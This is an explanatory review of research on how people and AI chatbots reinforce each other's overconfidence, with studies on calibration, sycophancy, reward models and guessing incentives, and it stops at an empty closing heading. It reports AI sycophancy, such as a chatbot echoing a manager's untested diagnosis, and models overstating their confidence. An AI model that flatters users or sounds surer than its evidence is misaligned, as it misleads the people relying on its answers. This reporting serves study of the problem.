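# How people and AI systems reinforce each other's overconfidence in joint decisions

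## What does it mean for a person and an AI to make each other overconfident?

A person and an AI system make each other overconfident when the person's certainty leads the AI to agree or express certainty, and the AI's answer then leaves the person more certain than the evidence justifies. The AI is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some studies use simpler systems that only sort cases into categories and give each a percentage.

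A manager whose shops have sold less for two quarters in a row is about 70% sure that a competitor's price cut is the main cause. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks whether her diagnosis sounds right. The chatbot says it is very plausible, explains how price competition reduces market share, and suggests matching the discount. She is now about 90% sure and orders the discount. Every sentence of the reply may have been true. But the chatbot had no sales figures for individual shops, no information about a checkout page that had stopped working on some phones, and no explanation except hers, so its agreement gave her little reason to be 20 points more confident.

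### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is the probability a person or model gives that their answer is right. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The certainty a chatbot expresses in words or numbers (its stated confidence) can differ from the probabilities it computes internally, and the manager sees only the stated confidence.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the predictor is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are, it is underconfident.

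To compress this into one number, researchers mostly use the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, drop the plus or minus sign, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

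Suppose a chatbot answers twenty questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets seven right, a gap of 20 percentage points. It states 60% confidence on the other ten and gets six right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated chatbot would score 0.

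A high score on this measure does not by itself mean overconfidence, because the formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. If eight of the ten 60% answers in the example were right, average confidence and overall accuracy would match at 75%, but the error would rise to 0.20, because the chatbot would be 20 points too sure in one group and 20 points too unsure in the other. To identify overconfidence, one has to check the direction of the gap in each group. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, points out that a low score does not mean high accuracy either. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence scores a perfect 0, even though it cannot tell cats from anything else. The score also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Pavlovic gets 0.104 for nine predictions in five groups, while sorting the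 same nine into ten groups gives roughly 0.18.

The same measure works for people. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 participants to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and to rate their confidence on a slider from 51% to 100%. The researchers then computed each participant's expected calibration error the same way they would for a model.

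Measuring overconfidence this way requires many answers and a record of which were right. The manager has one question, and she may never learn why her sales are falling. For a single judgment, overconfidence has to mean more confidence than the available evidence supports. The two meanings are consistent, because someone whose confidence always matched her evidence would, over many questions, be right about 70% of the time when she was 70% sure.

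### The two influences

One influence runs from the AI to the person, whose confidence changes when the chatbot sounds sure or simply agrees. The experiment by Li and colleagues studied only this influence. Their AI was a conventional classifier whose confidence came from the profile it was given, so nothing a participant said or felt could change it. They looked for confidence alignment, the drift of one party's confidence towards the level the other expresses. They found that participants' confidence moved both up and down towards the AI's, with some who began surer than the AI becoming less sure. Alignment can therefore cause overconfidence, but it can also correct it when a person aligns with an AI that is less confident than they are.

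The person also influences the AI. When a user states a belief firmly, the model's answer leans towards it. Much of the worry concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Some leaning is reasonable, though, because the user's opinion can be evidence. The manager works in the business, so her opinion gives the model information about her shops. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, allows for this. It has a model estimate the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed third party predicting that outcome, then with the user predicting it. It also compares the model's revisions with those required by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. If the estimate moves further when the user makes the prediction than when the third party does, the extra movement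 comes from who is speaking.

Mutual reinforcement requires the person and the AI to influence each other. If only the AI influences the person, her confidence shifts in response to its answer but goes no further. If only the person influences the AI, it becomes more agreeable but she doesn't become more confident. A feedback loop forms when the manager, now 90% confident, tells the chatbot she is practically certain about the price cut, and it responds with a firmer answer than before. Researchers have studied each influence alone far more often than the full loop, and evidence of one influence doesn't establish that the loop occurs.

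### Adviser, partner, or decider

The damage overconfidence does depends on who makes the decision. Li and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, and much of the research on joint decisions falls under one of them.

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides, as when an investor weighs an AI's tip against her own view of the market. The manager and her chatbot are another example. The person's confidence determines whether she looks any further before acting.

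Under another arrangement, the AI is an equal partner, and a fixed rule combines the two answers. Li and colleagues used a rule that adopts the answer given with more confidence. It works well if both parties are calibrated and badly if one is not. Suppose a person states 95% confidence on yes-or-no questions but gets 60% of them right, while her AI partner states 80% and gets 80% right. If their mistakes are independent, she is right in only about 27% of the cases where they disagree, yet the rule adopts her answer every time.

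In other cases, the AI decides and a person supervises. Li and colleagues give the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, where the software handles normal driving and remote staff help in unusual situations. The supervisor's confidence in the AI then matters, because a supervisor who is too sure of it will step in late or not at all. Both supervisors and people who take advice from an AI are at risk of automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output instead of looking for information and checking it themselves.

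The loop starts most easily when the AI is a conversational adviser, because the user's message gives the model her opinion and usually shows how certain she is. A supervisor who sees a decision only after the AI has made it has much less opportunity to influence it. In all three arrangements of Li and colleagues' experiment, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and the AI never saw theirs. This design is good for isolating the AI's influence on people, but it is quite unlike an ordinary chat.

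### What agreement is worth

The chatbot's agreement could justify the manager's move from 70% to 90%. Suppose her question is yes-or-no (is the price cut the main cause?) and she consults an adviser who reaches his own view and is right 80% of the time. He will agree with her 80% of the time if she is right, but only 20% of the time if she is wrong, because he would have to be wrong too. His agreement is thus four times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, so it multiplies her odds by four. Her 70% amounts to odds of 7 to 3, which become 28 to 3, or about 90%.

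Now suppose the adviser echoes her half the time, whether or not she is right, and thinks for himself the other half. He then agrees in 90% of cases when she is right (all of the echoes and four fifths of the rest) and in 60% when she is wrong. Because his agreement is only one and a half times as likely when she is right, it should raise her confidence only to 78%. If he always echoed her, his agreement should not change her confidence at all.

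| How the adviser answers | Chance he agrees if she is right | Chance he agrees if she is wrong | Confidence his agreement warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on his own judgment | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Echoes her half the time | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Always echoes her | 100% | 100% | 70% |

A manager who mistakes a pure echo of her own view for an independent opinion will be 90% confident when she should be 70% confident, even though her arithmetic is correct. An adviser who echoes her half the time can disagree only when he is thinking for himself, so his disagreement should count as much as an independent adviser's and lower her confidence to about 37%.

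The principle behind the table comes from the philosophy of testimony. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how much weight a layperson should give to agreement among several experts. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own testimony. Even someone who repeats another's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds nothing if he is just as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Agreement counts as evidence only if the second person would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong.

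Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second party may reach the conclusion independently, like another eyewitness. Or he may start from the first party's reasons, look for objections she had not considered, and find that those objections fail. A chatbot could in principle do either, but the one in the example neither worked from the sales data without hearing the manager's theory nor tested that theory against the other things that make sales fall.

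In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general claim that non-independent agreement adds nothing, and argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Some caution about the general claim seems warranted, because if a follower carefully chose his guru from among several, that choice is some evidence in the guru's favour. But it is hard to see how this would make the echoing chatbot's agreement count as evidence, since the chatbot did not choose this manager as a good judge of retail and would have agreed just as readily with another manager who held the opposite theory.

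Independent agreement, on the other hand, deserves more weight than many people would give it. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) consider a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague who, working separately, is 96% sure. Averaging the two would make the first doctor slightly less sure after learning that her colleague agrees, which seems absurd. Their rule multiplies the odds instead and puts both doctors at about 99.8%. Applied to 70% and 80%, it gives the manager's 90%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) offers a reason to trust the rule, at least for opinions about objective chances: it has the effect of adding the other person's evidence to one's own. But if the chatbot's only evidence about these particular shops is the manager's own summary, applying the rule without adjustment counts that summary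 twice.

The rule takes the other party's confidence as input, so it can also go wrong when that confidence is inflated. Suppose the adviser is fully independent and right 80% of the time, but says he is 95% sure. If the manager takes him at his word, her confidence rises to 98%, when his record supports only 90%. An adviser can therefore mislead her either by being overconfident or by echoing her, and a chatbot can do both at once.

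This can happen without vanity or wishful thinking by the user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a user who reasons flawlessly from what she sees. Her only mistake is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample of the world when the chatbot has picked them to fit her hypothesis. She grows steadily more confident in that hypothesis but gets no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) starts from the same error, modeling a user who believes a flattering chatbot is impartial.

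A rise in confidence after talking to an AI is therefore an error only if it exceeds what the new information supports. An experiment that measures only the rise does not show overconfidence. If the chatbot had gone through the manager's figures and found that sales fell only in the shops near the competitor, 90% confidence might have been too low.

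## Why do AI models sound surer than they should?

The chatbot in the example called the manager's diagnosis very plausible and gave no number. If she had asked for one, it might have answered 90%, and the probabilities it computed while writing might have matched neither the phrase nor the number. Whether a model counts as overconfident therefore depends on which of these researchers measure. Sycophancy can raise a model's certainty further, but models are overconfident even when a user asks a neutral question.

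### Computed probability, stated confidence and tone

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and treat them as the model's confidence in each option. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure this way, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers can instead show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the word "true", a measure called P(True).

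Researchers measure stated confidence by asking the model for a percentage, or for a label between "very low" and "very high". This works with any chatbot, whereas the internal probabilities of commercial models are often unavailable, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues point out in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). To measure tone, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counts the phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain that", and those that weaken it, such as "perhaps".

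These measures can disagree widely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on four-option knowledge questions, asking about each option in turn, right or wrong. For the chat version of the larger Qwen3 model, the expected calibration error was 0.19 with P(True) and 0.68 with a stated percentage. Because only one option in four is right, a model that stated 93% for every option would score 0.68.

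Small models show the same split. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their internal probabilities over the possible tokens distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better. The stated figure therefore omits some of the information that users need and the model contains. But Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, for the chat models of that time, stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities.

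Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. When it appeared as the model's own, confidence averaged 18 points higher if stated as a percentage and 27 points higher if expressed in labels. A user who asks a chatbot how sure it is of what it just told her therefore tends to get the higher figure.

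### Five models and 545 people on the same kind of question

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between models and people. The researchers wanted questions that the models had to reason about and could not have memorised. They used an algorithm that took facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and derived new ones by logical rules. For example, it derives that Haruki Murakami is located in Japan from the facts that he is located in Kyoto and that Kyoto is in Japan. This gave 10,000 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Each model answered, explained its reasoning, listed the facts it had used, and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

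For the human comparison, the researchers gave each participant ten questions from a checked subset of 2,000. The payment scheme rewarded participants most for reporting their confidence honestly.

| | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |
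| People (subset) | 66% | 70% | 4 |

Accuracy varied widely between models, but stated confidence hardly varied. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, yet its stated confidence was as high as GPT-4o's. People answered only a subset of 2,000 questions, so the comparison with them is slightly fairer on that subset. There, GPT-4o was 26 points overconfident and o1 was 15, still far more than people were. The human figure excludes 43 participants who often reported less than 50% confidence, which makes little sense on a yes-or-no question. With them included, people were only about one point overconfident.

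When they stated 100% confidence, people and models were about equally accurate. People were right 81% of the time, and GPT-4o about 80%. At lower confidence, their accuracy diverged. On the lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to the data, GPT-4o was right only about 54% of the time when it stated 90%, against roughly 76% for people. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least about a subject misjudge their own knowledge most. A simpler explanation is that the models put nearly every answer near the top of the scale, so a small drop in stated confidence goes with a large drop in accuracy.

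A second experiment tested how model answers affect people. Participants answered ten questions and gave their confidence, then could revise both. A control group revised without help. A second group first saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw the answer along with the model's stated confidence.

| | Right, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence (points), before → after |
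|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| AI answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 |
| AI answer and its confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 |

These averages support the paper's claim that model input more than doubles overconfidence. Compared with the control group, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points. Overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the confidence figure. Adding that figure did not significantly improve accuracy.

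People who started out less sure than the median participant accounted for almost all of the change. Their accuracy rose by 8.6 points with the AI's answer alone and by 11.9 points with the confidence figure, while their overconfidence rose by 7.0 and 14.1 points, respectively. Mutual reinforcement is most worrying when someone starts out too sure, but here the AI's answer mostly made unsure people too sure. The models weren't given the participants' views, so the experiment covers only the AI's influence on the person.

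People also failed to discount the weaker advice. When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answers did not improve accuracy, yet overconfidence rose by 16 points among participants who could see the lower confidence score.

Whether such help is worthwhile depends on how people act on their confidence. In a formal model, Sun and colleagues show that AI input helps when the payoff depends only on getting the answer right. When people also decide how much to invest based on their confidence, they can lose more by overinvesting than they gain from the extra accuracy. The manager is in this second situation because her discount costs money in every shop.

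### Raters and reward models that favour assertive answers

All five models in that study date from before 2025, but developers still use the same basic training process. They first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then adjust it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of six models. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher in the chat versions, but the expected calibration error of the answer probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22 on average. Most of that increase came from the later training, and a smaller part from the chat format. The comparison treats the later training as a single step, so it cannot separate the effect of preference training from the rest.

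Preference training could plausibly make models overconfident. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose one answer tells the manager that the price cut explains her falling sales, and the other that it might, but that nobody can know without figures for each shop. A rater who has never seen the shops cannot check either answer and may well prefer the one that seems more complete. If enough raters choose this way, the reward model scores assertive wording higher than hedged wording, even when the hedge is justified. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, argues that this is how models learn to produce what looks like knowledge.

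Preference training seems to make AI models sound surer more by penalising doubt than by rewarding certainty. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) 0.82, and statements with weakeners (expressions of doubt) −1.86. The human raters also disliked weakeners and did not favour strengtheners. Models with preference training used more strengtheners than weakeners, while base models and models with only instruction training did the reverse.

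Training puts similar pressure on models to state high percentages when they report their confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models the same answer with either a high or a low confidence score attached. Every reward model tested tended to prefer the high-confidence version, some much more strongly than others. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a related finding by Hosking and colleagues that human preference scores give too much weight to assertiveness relative to factual accuracy. These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how the overconfidence arose than of how strongly current training encourages it.

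### Tests that reward guessing

Models also learn to answer when they should say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of development. The errors begin in the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from anything else it has read. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model's internal probabilities can be quite reasonable at this point. But a model that gives every date a 1 in 365 chance still has to write one down, and the reader sees a plain statement.

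Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "I don't know" also gets 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same 30% guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

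on average, and abstaining is better. In general, if a guess has a chance p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, the average score is p − (1 − p) × L. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A cost of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a cost of 3 above 75%, and a cost of 9 above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods, so a method that makes a model guess more can look like progress.

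Two OpenAI models illustrate this. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table below apply the scoring formula to those results.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
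| Average score if a wrong answer costs 1 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 | −2.01 | −0.56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy even though it makes almost three times as many errors. (Neither model was told of any penalty, and both might have abstained more if they had been.) In the later, peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if its answers conflicted. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would reject the change. But with a 1-point penalty for errors, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

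The argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why the guesses sound sure. A model could guess and add that it is only 30% confident, and a test that grades only the final answer would give it the same mark. The guesses sound sure because human raters dislike hedging and reward models score it lower. Developers also don't have to maximize their scores on these tests. OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on this test.

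### How current models compare

Measurements from 2026 suggest that overconfidence has shrunk a good deal in some models and much less in others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They graded each model by its Brier score, the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875.

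Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, so newer models aren't necessarily well calibrated. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score is not purely a sign of good calibration. A human volunteer scored 0.105, but one person with a minute per question is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

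Newer models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on questions where the relevant evidence was either easy to find or buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time in both conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap is smaller than the 30-point gap Sun and colleagues found for GPT-4o, but the two studies' questions were too different to establish a trend. Confidence ratings still cluster at the top of the scale. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave only five answers a confidence between 60% and 89%, and only one of those was right.

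AI models are also still poor at declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how each SimpleQA answer would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But under scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four averaged below zero, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

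In all of these tests, researchers either ask the model for a percentage or tell it the penalty for a mistake. People chatting with an AI rarely do either. The manager has only the model's tone to judge its confidence by, and a model that gives a well-calibrated percentage on request may still write to her without expressing any doubt.

When a user asks a model for numerical confidence estimates, comparing them can be useful even if each one is too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and forecast its chance on each. After an audit removed 13, it attempted the other 87. Its forecasts ranked the problems moderately well. When a problem it solved was paired with one it failed to solve, the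 solved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

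## What does a confident AI answer do to a person's own confidence?

People tend to assume that a confident adviser is knowledgeable. In 2004 the psychologists Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic. In their experiments, people judged the more confident of two financial advisers to know more. The heuristic works reasonably well with people, because those who know a subject usually sound surer about it than those who don't. It works badly with AI models like those Sun and colleagues tested, whose stated confidence hardly varied with their accuracy.

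People who work together also become similarly confident. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Bang and colleagues in which group members made perceptual judgments and reported their confidence as a number. Their average confidence was more similar when they worked together than when they worked alone, even if some were more accurate than others. In a later experiment, partners' confidence converged even when they only saw each other's answers and confidence ratings, and the effect could persist when they went back to working alone. This does little harm when partners are equally accurate. But if one is right 80% of the time and the other 64%, the same level of confidence is too high or too low for at least one of them.

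### An AI that was 80% sure

Li and colleagues tested whether people's confidence drifts towards an AI's in the same way, using an AI that participants could not influence. Each of the 270 participants predicted incomes from 120 profiles: 40 alone, then 40 alongside the AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was a random forest, a conventional program that combines the votes of many decision trees. On its 40 profiles, it was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants working unaided were right about 64% of the time, with no significant change from one stage to the next. Half of the participants learned after every profile whether they had been right.

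For each stage, the researchers measured the gap between a participant's average confidence in her own answers and the AI's 80.4%. In the middle stage, she gave her answer and her confidence before she saw the AI's prediction for that profile, so the measure shows a carry-over from earlier profiles rather than people giving in to the AI on a particular case. After seeing a series of confidence figures around 80%, people rated their confidence in their own judgments on new profiles closer to 80% too.

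The table gives the size of this shift since the first stage, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

| | Working with the AI | Alone again afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

People who got no feedback kept most of the shift in confidence after they stopped working with the AI. Feedback weakened the shift, presumably because people who see that they got a third of the profiles wrong have a reason not to feel 80% sure. The AI's role made no measurable difference, and even the confidence of participants who only watched the AI decide moved towards the AI's.

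The AI had a larger effect on the case at hand. Participants who received its predictions as advice could then revise their answers. Their average confidence was 7.9 points away from the AI's on their first answers and 3.0 points away on their final ones. Their final answers matched the AI's on 88% of profiles, including 19% where they had switched to its answer. Their confidence was also closer to the AI's when they agreed with it (3.3 points away) than when they didn't (6.8 points).

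The carry-over is less certain than the table suggests, because every participant worked with the AI and the AI's confidence was always about 80%. Most people started below that level, so anything that made them more confident over time, such as getting used to the task, would also have moved them closer to 80%. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people with unusually high ratings in one round tend to give more ordinary ones in the next. The partial return to earlier confidence levels after the AI was removed is better evidence, because a practice effect should not reverse. Testing a second AI with only 60% confidence would have settled the question.

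### Why calibration got worse for most people

Whether moving towards 80% helps depends on where a person starts. Take someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident, which makes her 8 points overconfident. If the AI draws her up to 78%, she is 14 points overconfident and no more accurate than before. Someone equally accurate who starts at 90% and comes down to 85% is better calibrated than he was. Li and colleagues sorted participants this way by their confidence while working with the AI:

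| Participant | Number | Effect of moving towards the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, but less sure than the AI | 201 | Calibration worsens |
| Overconfident, and surer than the AI | 25 | Calibration improves |
| Underconfident, and less sure than the AI | 44 | Improves at first, worsens if confidence overshoots accuracy |
| Underconfident, but surer than the AI | 0 | Calibration worsens |

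The 201 typical participants were slightly overconfident and worked with an AI that was better at the task than they were. The AI's confidence matched its own accuracy but was too high for theirs. Even a well-calibrated AI can therefore make people overconfident.

In the largest group, people whose confidence was closer to the AI's did have higher calibration errors, with a correlation of −0.80 between distance and error after adjusting for accuracy. This is nearly a matter of arithmetic, because among overconfident people with the same accuracy, those with higher confidence must generally be worse calibrated. The change in how confidence related to accuracy is more informative. Participants' confidence was weakly correlated with their accuracy before they encountered the AI (0.17) but not significantly correlated with it afterwards, so comparing two participants' confidence no longer helped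 to identify the more accurate one.

Among the 90 participants who received advice, those with poorer calibration were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. They were more likely to stick to a wrong answer when the AI had the right one (a correlation of 0.34) and less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one (−0.23). Their final decisions were somewhat less accurate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the AI having raised people's confidence in themselves, since people who trust their own judgment more take less advice. Similarly, in an experiment with 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Both results compare different people, so some participants may have been both stubborn and overconfident from the start.

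Overconfidence in oneself and overreliance on an AI can thus have opposite effects, but only when the person and the AI disagree. The manager's chatbot agreed with her, so trusting either herself or the chatbot more led to the same discount. If she later asked another system and it identified the checkout page as the cause, her raised confidence would make her less likely to accept that answer.

### What readers infer from an explanation

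Unlike the income AI, which gave a percentage, a chatbot usually explains its answer in words, and the reader has to judge from the explanation how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They recorded the probability each model computed internally for its answer. They showed 301 participants the question and the model's explanation, without that probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

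The models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy much better than the participants' estimates did, a difference the paper calls the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by believing the models too often. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant who reasonably expected the higher accuracy chatbots achieve on everyday questions would have overestimated these models.

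That cannot explain the second gap, which is in telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same model, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities helped show which answers to doubt, but most of that information did not reach participants.

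In a further experiment, the AI's response began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one, or none beyond the answer itself. The opening words strongly affected people's confidence, which fell with each step down in certainty. Long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) also made people surer than short ones (34 words), and short ones made them surer than none. The extra text did not help them pick out the right answers. Their estimates favoured the right answer over the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which is no real difference.

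The participants had little else to judge by. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject did not judge the answers significantly better. The manager knows far more about her shops than these participants knew about college physics, so she might recognize a weak explanation more often. But she asked about a theory she already held, and she would read several paragraphs on how price competition works as support for it.

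Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the model's answer, whereas Li and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own. In the manager's case, the chatbot's answer is her own diagnosis, so if a longer reply makes her surer that the chatbot is right, it also makes her surer that she was. This is an inference, because participants in the Steyvers experiment gave no opinion before they read the model's answer. The experiment also used older models, although the effect of length depends on how people read and may have changed less than the models have. Matching the wording to the model's internal probability narrowed both gaps, which makes it one of several tests of showing users calibrated confidence.

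### Higher scores, overrated

People can also be wrong about how well they have done with an AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants in the AI groups had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once for each problem. At the end, all participants estimated how many they had got right. In the second study, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI.

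| | Problems solved (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, people overrated themselves by almost four problems with or without ChatGPT, even with money at stake. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 problems and estimates by 3.5, so the study does not show that it made the overestimate larger in absolute terms. Arguably, the overestimate should instead be compared with the number of problems people got wrong, because someone who solves 13 problems has less room to exaggerate than someone who solves 10. By that measure, the group with ChatGPT claimed credit for 57% of the problems they got wrong, and the group without it for 38%. On either comparison, people did not judge their work more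 accurately when ChatGPT improved it.

Users' confidence in individual answers would have been little help in deciding which ones to recheck. In the first study, it averaged 82 out of 100 on problems they got right and 77 on those they got wrong.

Most of the error seems to come from what people believed about ChatGPT. After the first study, they estimated that it would solve about 18 of the 20 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65. Someone who believes that estimate and mostly follows ChatGPT's answers will naturally put her own score at 16 or 17. About 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often copying in the question and taking the answer. A smaller group of 31 people described ChatGPT as a partner, with phrases like "we did this", and overestimated their scores by about five problems. This result is consistent with the concern about joint decisions, but the group is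 too small to support much.

The paper also reports that people who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. The correlation between technical understanding of AI and overestimation was 0.21, or about 4% of the variation between people. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, had no significant correlation with overestimation, though people who scored higher on them were more confident. Because the questionnaire relies on people's descriptions of their own knowledge, someone who overrates her test score may also overrate her understanding of AI. The result therefore gives little reason to think that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

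### Do people notice the AI's influence?

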